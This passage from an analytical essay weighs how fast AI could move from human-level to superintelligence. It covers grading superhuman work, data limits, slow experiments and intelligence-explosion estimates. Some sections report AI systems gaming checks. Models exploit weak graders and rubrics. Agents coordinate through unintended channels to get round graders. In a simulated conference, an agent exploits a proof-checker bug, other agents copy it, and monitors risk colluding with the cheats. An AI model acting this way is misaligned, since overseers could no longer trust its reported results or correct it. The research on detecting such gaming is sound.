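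A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided the shortage of old text by using simulated planets. The researchers gave a model data from many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, then checked whether it had found the law. The model had learned something about the orbits, 张 writes, but it produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system. A model can evidently predict well without finding the simple concept that explains its predictions. Keyon Vafa, the study's lead author, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team asked only whether AI had made the leap from prediction to explanation so far, not whether it could.

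Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author, sees more originality in AI's mathematics. According to 张, he says the AI that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. This is evidence against the claim that AI can only rearrange existing concepts. It is weaker evidence that AI can form concepts from raw observations, because mathematics is already expressed in symbols.

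### Whether computation alone can form new concepts

The strong reading comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation is a way of describing a physical process, not part of the process itself. Voltages in a chip, for example, vary continuously and count as ones and zeros only because somebody treats them that way. Lerchner holds that only an agent with experiences can divide continuous physics into meaningful symbols. On this view, a program can rearrange symbols but cannot create the basic concepts behind them. If he is right, an individual AI without experiences would reach a limit that more computing power could not remove, though Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs might still become superintelligent.

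Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the obstacle lies in language models, not in computation generally. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein needed abduction to reach general relativity, because he had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. As a remedy, he proposes AI that can simulate the physical world consistently. If he is right, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would include the time needed to develop such systems, but it could still close.

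Lerchner's paper is mainly about consciousness, and applying it to discovery requires the further assumption that only something with experiences can find a useful new concept. Scientific theories seem more like a calculation, which gives a real answer even when simulated, than like a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet when simulated. If an unconscious program had printed the equations of general relativity in 1911, astronomers could have used them to correctly predict how the Sun bends starlight.

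Simple programs have already recovered scientific laws from measurements. Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* reports that in 2009, researchers at Cornell University gave a program data from a swinging pendulum, and it found Newton's second law. A defender of the strong reading could reply that people chose what to measure and which mathematical operations the program could use. The same reply applies to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess after people gave it the board and the rules.

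But if human choices of that kind disqualify a discovery, then a robot with a camera could never make one either, because engineers decided how the camera turns light into numbers. No experiment could then refute the strong reading, but it would no longer predict what such a robot could achieve. It gives little reason to expect AI to stop at human level.

The weak reading is more plausible, and its effect on the gap would vary between fields. AI could go far beyond experts where existing concepts still have many unexplored consequences, as they do in much of mathematics and engineering. It would be more likely to slow down where the next advance needs a new concept drawn from observations of the physical world.

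## How checking results and gathering experience could slow progress

An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person may have a thousand times as many ideas, but it still has to find out which are good. Thinking faster doesn't by itself give it a reliable way to judge work that is better than any human's, or experience of what happens when someone tries an idea in the world.

How much checking results slows progress depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof by confirming that every line follows from earlier ones, even if no mathematician could have found the proof. This helps explain why AI did so well in mathematics in 2026. But if an AI advises a supermarket chain to close its small shops and expand home delivery, the chain may need five years to find out whether profits rise. Even then, it won't know how the small shops would have done. The plan might be better than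 any executive's, but neither the chain nor the AI could tell for years.

### Why checking gets harder above human level

Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem." AI developers need tests and feedback that measure general ability, still work once AI surpasses human level, and expand as quickly as AI improves. Without them, progress could stall, or AI could learn to exploit flaws in weaker tests.

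A test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. In a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Toby Ord gives the example of the AIME mathematics competition. Models went from solving a couple of percent of the problems in late 2024 to solving nearly all of them by the end of 2025. If two models both score 100%, the test can't show which is better, and training on it can't reward further improvement. Developers can write harder tests, but models are reaching near-perfect scores on new ones faster and faster.

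Even the best human experts would struggle to grade a superintelligence's work, much as a beginner watching two chess grandmasters can spot an illegal move but can't reliably tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. Human experts would also be far too slow. If a model makes a million attempts at hard tasks during training and an expert needs ten minutes to grade each one, the grading takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work.

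Developers therefore use automatic graders, which are often AI models themselves. Their mistakes do more damage as the tasks get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts:

- If 500 attempts are correct, the grader accepts those and 5 wrong ones, so 99% of the accepted answers are right.
- If only 1 attempt is correct, the grader accepts it and about 10 wrong ones, so 9% of the accepted answers are right.

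The grader is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, developers who trained a model on the accepted answers would mostly be teaching it mistakes. The model would then produce more and more of the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Groups of AI agents can be especially thorough at finding such flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a pattern in recent incidents where agents had plenty of computing power and an automatic grader but couldn't reach their goals in the usual way. The agents began to coordinate, sometimes through communication channels that nobody had intended to give them, and to look for other ways. Developers design graders for the behaviour they expect, so a grader may detect almost nothing else.

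### Grading work that has no single right answer

For tasks without an automatic check, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The criteria for medical advice might include naming the most likely diagnosis, warning about a drug interaction and explaining when to go to hospital. A second model judges the answer against each criterion, and the model in training receives a reward based on the share its answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, cites work in which combining automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either method alone.

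*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the gains are real. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific tasks using one grader, then had a panel of three leading AI models judge the results. With weak graders, scores rose a lot during training, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's judgements. The weak graders gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, or for things an answer merely implied.

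Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the rubric omitted important faults, judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges that ignored it preferred the original. A better grader can't make up for a rubric that omits what matters, and once AI exceeds human level, people may not know what to include.

As a partial remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list, but it can't expose a fault that none of the criteria cover.

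Imperfect grading may matter less than these results suggest. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this stage of training still works well when some rewards are wrong. Both findings could be right, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time. A cheap grader might be good enough for tasks that models often get right, but fail on work that hardly anyone can judge.

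### Ways to judge superhuman work

AI could create new tests as fast as models master the old ones. For example, two AIs could compete in a game that only one can win, which gives a clear result however good they both become. One AI could also set problems for another to solve. But Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem to turn a manageable number of such tests into a measure of general intelligence. Developers could instead reward progress towards an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery, which has no maximum score. But discoveries are rare, so the AI would get little feedback, and only slowly.

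AI could also monitor other AI for cheating. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study think these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. A monitoring system would also have to prevent the monitors from colluding with the cheats or being persuaded by them.

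Even mathematics depends on software that may have flaws. Programmers can fix a proof checker and recheck every proof, but they have no comparable way to make a program recognise a good five-year business strategy today.

A proof checker also doesn't identify which theorems are worth proving. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if an AI worked through all possible mathematical statements, settling one every microsecond, the stars would burn out before it reached the Erdős conjecture that AI refuted in May 2026.

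### The dispute over real-world experience

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that most jobs take practice to do well, and that AI companies lack the material for AI to practise on. Most of what the internet has about jobs describes the work or gives advice, and very little records the work step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

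He doesn't expect more efficient learning to solve the problem, because an AI that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing where there are no examples. He also doubts that simulations can supply the missing examples. People reveal whether they will buy a new product only when they can buy it, so a simulation would have to guess what the AI needs to learn.

The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at tests without improving as much at real jobs. As evidence, he cites SWE-bench, a programming test based on real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

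His essay is about what would follow if AI could take over AI research. Speaking to Transformer in July 2026, Reed argued that a shortage of data would slow the research itself. AI researchers design experiments, decide which ideas are worth pursuing, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of what they know exists only in their heads, and AI would also need some knowledge that depends on studies nobody has run. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that AI would still need months of recordings to begin with, and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Many small delays of this kind could add several years.

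The shortage of specialists that Peter McIntyre described limits how quickly his company can build practice environments, which supports part of this case. Recordings may not be an easy substitute because, according to Transformer, they are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Mechanize, another company that builds environments, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single weakness in a model. At that rate, 1,000 engineers would need about a year to fix 50,000 weaknesses. AI could do much of the building, but the work would still have to wait for experts wherever only they can tell a realistic task from a bad one.

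Tom Davidson replies in Forethought that today's training methods are a poor guide to how future AI will learn. He expects AI to invent an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as a person and could learn from messy recordings, as an apprentice learns by watching. He distinguishes this algorithm from the network it trains. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games by practising each. A physicist likewise can't treat patients, but the same brain could have learned medicine.

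With such an algorithm, Davidson thinks, AI companies could gather the data quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have:

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

Davidson rounds this to 300 years of experience per job. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow that person.

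Reed argues that evolution shaped human learning through a wide variety of real problems, which an isolated data centre would lack. Davidson points out that human learning evolved for tasks like hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory. AI companies can also test directly whether a learning algorithm generalises. They could develop it on mathematics and programming, try it on accounting software or *World of Warcraft*, and keep improving it until it copes with unfamiliar tasks.

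Davidson responds well to the worry that AI needs too many examples, but less well to Reed's claim that some examples don't exist yet. AlphaZero's success at both chess and Go shows that one algorithm can learn different things when it has unlimited practice and clear results, but not that it can learn without them.

### What four months of recordings would miss

The 333 years of experience would all come from the same four months. Ord told 80,000 Hours that pooling many workers' experience would help AI with an unusual client but not with an event that happens once in a decade. If one worker would see a certain type of client once every 50 years, the recordings would contain six or seven examples. But if a crisis hits the whole industry once every ten years, the chance that it begins during those four months is about 1 in 30. The recordings also wouldn't follow any two-year project from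 start to finish.

Ord says that to teach a model to run a cafe profitably by the trial and error that works in mathematics, developers would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes. That number depends on AI continuing to learn as inefficiently as it does now, since a person might succeed after one or two failures. But it takes months to find out whether even one cafe can make money.

Ord therefore separates intelligence from capability. A newly trained superintelligence might be like a brilliant new graduate, who is the best applicant for any entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. Senior people know their organisation's culture, have earned their colleagues' trust and have lived through a few crises. Ord guesses that AI might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

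This delay lengthens the gap between AGI and superintelligence if a superintelligent AI has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field, as Genewein and colleagues require, because it must first gain the experience. If superintelligence means an exceptional ability to learn, the graduate already qualifies.

AI would also need permission to watch people work. Companies may refuse to share their records, because an AI trained on them could end up helping competitors. Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects many companies to agree if the AI company pays enough or promises them exclusive use of the resulting AI. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Employees may be harder to persuade. According to Ord, Meta tried recording its staff's work to train AI, but dropped the plan after the data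 leaked and staff revolted.

### Experiments that AI cannot hurry

Some experience takes time to gather even when everyone cooperates, because experiments have to wait for cells to divide and chemicals to react. Nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to replace experiments on the real one. Genewein and colleagues call the need to test new ideas against the physical world the "embodied bottleneck".

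Suppose a project needs ten experiments, one after another, and a human team spends 30 days thinking before each. An AI does the same thinking 100 times as fast.

| Length of each experiment | Human team | AI | AI's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 310 days | 13 days | 24 times |
| 30 days | 600 days | 303 days | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10.8 years | 10 years | 1.1 times |

Better thinking can help more than faster thinking. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need four instead of ten, the project with year-long experiments would take four years. The AI could also run experiments at the same time when none depends on another's result. But even people who expect very fast progress accept that some waiting would remain. Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

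Self-driving cars show how much real-world testing can slow AI down. In a case study that Transformer cites, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that these cars have taken decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero needed hours. Developers had to keep people safe, which limited how fast they could learn from each version. The comparison probably overstates the delay for future AI, because the cars also needed far more practice than a human driver. A better learning algorithm could remove that part of the delay.

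Waiting for experiments widens the gap by adding time to each step, whereas some other slowdowns multiply the time each step takes. Suppose four successive advances would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months without experiments, and each also needs three months of unavoidable experiments. They then take 11, 7, 5 and 4 months. Progress still accelerates, but no advance can take less than three months.

### Which fields these limits affect, and whether AI research is one

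The need to check results and gather experience limits progress least in mathematics and in programming tasks with clear specifications. It limits progress much more in medicine, management and politics, where results can take years and depend on living things or on other people's decisions. In engineering, the limit depends on how many tests a good simulator can replace, which is many for a new aircraft wing but far fewer for a new drug.

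AI research is closer to programming. Its experiments run on computers, and many finish quickly, although the largest need a lot of time and computing power. AI companies also do this research themselves. As Davidson notes in Forethought, they can study where AI fails at it, create practice tasks for those weaknesses and try again. Reed himself makes an exception for coding, where a company such as Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

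Davidson thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly, so companies may have to create data for most of the work researchers do. He considers it plausible that this will delay the automation of AI research. But that delay would come before AI matched human researchers, so it might postpone AGI without lengthening the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

After that point, checking results is likely to be a bigger obstacle than gathering experience, though its size depends on what researchers are trying to improve. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computing power, researchers can measure the saving directly. If they want a model with better business judgement than any executive, they first need a way to measure business judgement. AI could therefore quickly become more efficient and better at mathematics, but improve much more slowly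 at running companies. Slow progress in the fields where good work is hardest to recognise would then delay superintelligence in virtually every field.

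## How automated AI research could shorten the gap

Poor data, unfamiliar ideas and slow experiments would all lengthen the gap. AI that does AI research could shorten it, because each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one. A better aeroplane, by contrast, does little to help engineers design its replacement.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and how quickly the AIs looking for them become more numerous or more able.

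### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do every part of AI software research, from choosing a question to analysing the results.
2. A company runs many copies of this AI on the chips it already has.
3. The copies find better software, which here means algorithms, training methods, data and anything else that isn't hardware.
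4. With better software, the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones.
5. The stronger workforce looks for the next improvement, and the loop starts again.

If the loop keeps getting faster without any new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In practice, companies would keep buying chips. Eth and Davidson leave new chips out because chip factories take years to build, so progress could speed up most suddenly in software.

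Automated AI research could begin with a large workforce. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AIs able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might double every month or two once AI had taken over the research.

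Eth and Davidson use a simple example to explore whether progress would then get even faster. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs take three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then take four and a half months to write 18. The number of AIs keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

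Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The AIs have to write 2 papers, then 3, then 4.5, which takes them 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up even though each doubling is harder than the last. This pattern must break at some point, because otherwise the AIs would complete infinitely many doublings within eight months.

The workforce doubles each time, so progress slows down if the work more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles.

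### What r measures

Researchers describe this balance with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress can accelerate by itself if r is above 1, but fizzles if r is below 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

A rough way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to Eth and Davidson, computer algorithms of all kinds typically became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though they warn against putting much trust in this figure.

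They put more weight on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It made similar estimates for four other kinds of software.

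| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Combining better training with other gains, such as faster ways of running a model, might double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Their best guess is an r between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more chips to work with every year, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

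That range includes both outcomes, so the evidence makes an explosion plausible without making a fizzle unlikely. The upward adjustments are also judgements, not measurements. The image-recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. The figure also counts researchers without adjusting for how good they are or what they borrow from other fields.

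### From r to the length of the gap

The definition of r leads to an estimate of time. If software efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles, then one doubling of efficiency requires effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile, the same chips run twice as many researchers, which halves the time any given amount of work takes. So each doubling takes q times as long as the last, where

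q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes t months, then N doublings take

t + tq + tq² + … = t(1 − q^N)/(1 − q)

As an illustration, suppose that r is 1.2, the first doubling takes three months and superintelligence is eight doublings away. Then q is about 0.891, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. The total is

3 × (1 − 0.891^8)/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 17 months

Eight doublings make software 256 times as efficient. At a constant six months per doubling, they would take four years.

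All three numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. How much the number of doublings affects the length of the gap depends on r. In the next table, the first doubling still takes three months and the supply of chips stays fixed.

| r | Time for 8 doublings | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 years | 16,000 years |
| 0.8 | 4 years | 20 years |
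| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 10 months |

If r is well above 1, the later doublings are so quick that a strict definition of superintelligence, such as the one from Genewein and colleagues, would add little to the gap. If r is below 1, a strict definition would add a lot, because the last few doublings take most of the time. The very long times in the table wouldn't occur in practice, since new chips would eventually contribute more than new software. But the current evidence still leaves the length of the gap very uncertain, as values of r within Eth and Davidson's range give anything from ten months to 64 years.

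### What running out of human data does to the timing

In his later piece for Forethought, Davidson expects the loss of human examples to make every step harder by about the same amount, so progress would still accelerate.

In the formula, a fixed handicap changes t but not q. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the 17 months become 25, but the doublings still get faster. A growing handicap can slow progress instead. Suppose the first doubling has no handicap, but the handicap then grows by a factor of 1.2 with each doubling. Each doubling then takes 0.891 × 1.2 ≈ 1.07 times as long as the last, and the eight doublings take about 31 months.

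| Doubling | No handicap | Fixed handicap of 50% | Handicap that grows 20% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 2nd | 2.7 months | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 4th | 2.1 months | 3.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 8th | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |
| All eight | 17 months | 25 months | 31 months |

Davidson's claim therefore holds if the handicap is fixed, but not if it grows fast enough. Progress stops accelerating once the handicap grows by more than a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r) per doubling, which is an increase of 12% if r is 1.2, 22% if r is 1.4 and 41% if r is 2. Progress could therefore keep accelerating under a steadily worsening handicap if r is high, but not if r is barely above 1.

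The growing handicap would also look milder at first. After five doublings, an AI with the growing handicap is still slightly ahead of one with the fixed handicap, then falls behind on the sixth. Anyone watching the early doublings might conclude that running out of human data had done little harm.

Which kind of handicap is more likely depends on its cause. The handicap from losing human demonstrations looks fairly fixed, since expert-level demonstrations are of little use to an AI whether it is slightly or far above that level. The paradigm tax should disappear once AI learns efficiently. The handicap from checking results is more likely to grow, because a grader's mistakes do more damage as problems get harder. This effect may be weak in AI research, where a computer can measure many improvements directly.

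A growing handicap has the same effect as a lower r. In the illustration, it reduces an r of 1.2 to an effective r of about 0.9. Past estimates of r can't show whether this will happen, because they come from years when human experts could still supply better data.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that research has diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence such as Bloom's work on Moore's law to argue that self-improving AI would soon face diminishing returns too.

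Diminishing returns are already part of r, however, and they don't by themselves imply a fizzle. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of components on a chip doubled roughly 20 times over about four decades. The 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and his co-authors estimated is just over four doublings, so each doubling of researchers accompanied about five doublings of components per chip. Using research spending instead, Davidson estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high.

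So the dispute is about how fast returns diminish. The best estimates of r are much closer to 1 for AI software than for chips, so Thorstad's objection is stronger for software.

Returns could also get worse as software improves. Any given set of chips limits how capable software can become, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human level. People were simply the first animals on Earth able to do science, and they vary widely in ability. The first AIs able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves much room for more efficient learning.

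Even a short explosion would matter for the gap. Suppose r is 1.2 for the first four doublings and then drops to 0.8. The time per doubling falls from 3.0 months to 2.1, then rises to 4.2 by the eighth doubling. All eight take about 24 months, seven more than if r had stayed at 1.2. Progress would stop accelerating in less than a year, but AI would still become 256 times as efficient within two years.

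### Whether experiments need more computing power

Automated AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the experiments need chips. If a company's supply of chips is fixed, it could have a million brilliant automated researchers waiting to run experiments.

One simple model treats the speed of software progress as

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes this equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Under it, doubling labour with the same chips makes progress only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. r then has to exceed 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. With an r of 1.2, the eight doublings in the illustration would take about 53 months instead of 17.

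This correction applies only to estimates of r that don't account for computing power, such as Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. Multiplying that range by 0.55 gives 0.55 to 2.2, which is close to the 0.5 to 2 they suggest for a fixed supply of chips. The 0.5 to 2 range already reflects limited computing power, so applying the correction to it would count that limit twice.

In the model, a fixed set of chips also always allows the same number of experiments. Eth and Davidson disagree, because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a certain ability takes half as much computing power as before, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. They could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated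 researchers might plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting and stop a test as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for a model to use, need little computing power.

These replies are strongest if small experiments reliably show what works in large models. If they don't, researchers must test their ideas on models nearly as big as the largest ones. The largest models grow as algorithms improve, because companies use much of the saved compute to build stronger systems. A fixed set of chips could then run only about the same number of full-size tests, however efficient the software became.

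In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures on research staff and computing power at four AI companies to test whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They tried two reasonable models, and the answer was yes in one and no in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models. The answer depends on which experiments count, and this can't be determined from public data.

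Training takes time as well. In early 2025, pretraining a leading model kept large data centres busy for months. If each new generation of AI needed two months of training, eight generations would take at least 16 months, no matter how fast the AIs could think. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it more capable. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right as long as efficiency keeps rising quickly, but the company would have to give up some capability in every generation to save time.

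Recent statements from Anthropic support the view that software can drive progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each to train, as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects that progress could speed up as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much.

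However, these figures cover only the final training of a model. A company might need thousands of experiments that use a lot of computing power to find an algorithm that trains an excellent model with little. The figures show that better software can reduce the number of chips needed for final training, but not that researchers could have found that software with fewer chips. McCandlish himself still calls computing power an important foundation of AI research.

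Even people who expect an intelligence explosion think that chips would limit its speed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting AI companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion by a year.

### Whether past progress overstates r

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it. Once training runs are 1,000 times larger, the same design makes training 4 times as efficient. Anyone who measures progress then will credit the researchers with a fourfold gain, although most of it came from having more chips. In a software intelligence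 explosion with a fixed supply of chips, the design would still make training only 1.1 times as efficient.

In September 2026, Davidson wrote for Forethought that algorithmic progress might be half as fast without growth in training runs. That would halve r, which could easily prevent an explosion. By late November he thought the effect was probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Once a new design is part of the standard that later models have to beat, its growing usefulness no longer counts as new progress.

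In his example of this bias, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as the 2026 ones to do equally well, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But the gain is only 2.5-fold when it tests the new algorithms with only as much computing power as the 2025 model used. Measured in doublings, both the rate of progress and r would be about a quarter lower than the company's figure implies.

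These numbers are also invented, and the bias would be smaller in a comparison over a few months. Still, reducing r by a quarter would turn 1.2 into 0.9. If r is close to 1, even a modest bias could change whether the forecast is an explosion or a fizzle.

Eth and Davidson raise a related problem, which is that each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for models of that size before. With a fixed supply of chips, these easy improvements would run out and no new ones would replace them. Measuring more often wouldn't solve this problem, because measurements taken while computing power is growing would count all of these easy gains as ordinary software progress.

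Better data causes a similar uncertainty. If it produced half of the measured gains, r partly reflects how easy it was to collect good human examples. Once those run out, improving data might take twice as much work as before, with the work required rising no faster than it used to. In that case r stays the same, and the slowdown is the fixed one that Davidson describes. But each doubling of effort might instead produce only half as many doublings from better data. Then r falls by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9 in the illustration, and acceleration stops. Davidson's argument depends on the first case, which may well be correct, but nobody has measured which one applies.

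AI companies could resolve much of this. Davidson asks them to publish how well new algorithms perform at older scales. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published graphs of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses a large and growing part of how models improve. It also doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or more chips.

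### Evidence from Anthropic

The best direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether this was happening at Anthropic, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The team saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

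The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

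1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the growth, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, speeding up algorithms threefold takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. A twofold speed-up takes 4 times as much.
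3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This fits Cotra's figure, although people sometimes misjudge their own productivity. Cotra compares the effect to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, which is worth more than having ten colleagues.

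Davidson had done a similar calculation in the other direction. In a footnote to his Forethought piece, he guesses that when AI matches people at AI research, the two together might supply ten times as much labour as the people alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast and overall progress about twice as fast. The match with Cotra's figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations assume that labour and computing power matter about equally.

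Tadepalli questions how much of the speed-up came from AI. A company whose researchers produce far more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them, and extra chips also speed up research. After accounting for this, he estimates that AI caused less than half of the speed-up. He infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no more certain than METR's. But if he is right, Anthropic's results came from a loop that needed more and more chips, so they are weaker evidence for a loop that could run on software alone.

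Even a genuine doubling would not show that r is above 1. Over the past year, AI has taken over more and more of the work people used to do. This shift enlarges the research workforce even if software improves no faster, but it can happen only once. When AI does all of the research, further acceleration has to come from better software, and only then does the outcome depend on r. Cotra's extrapolation, which she herself calls naive, has the speed-up compounding until it leads to superintelligence within a year. That assumes the transition goes smoothly.

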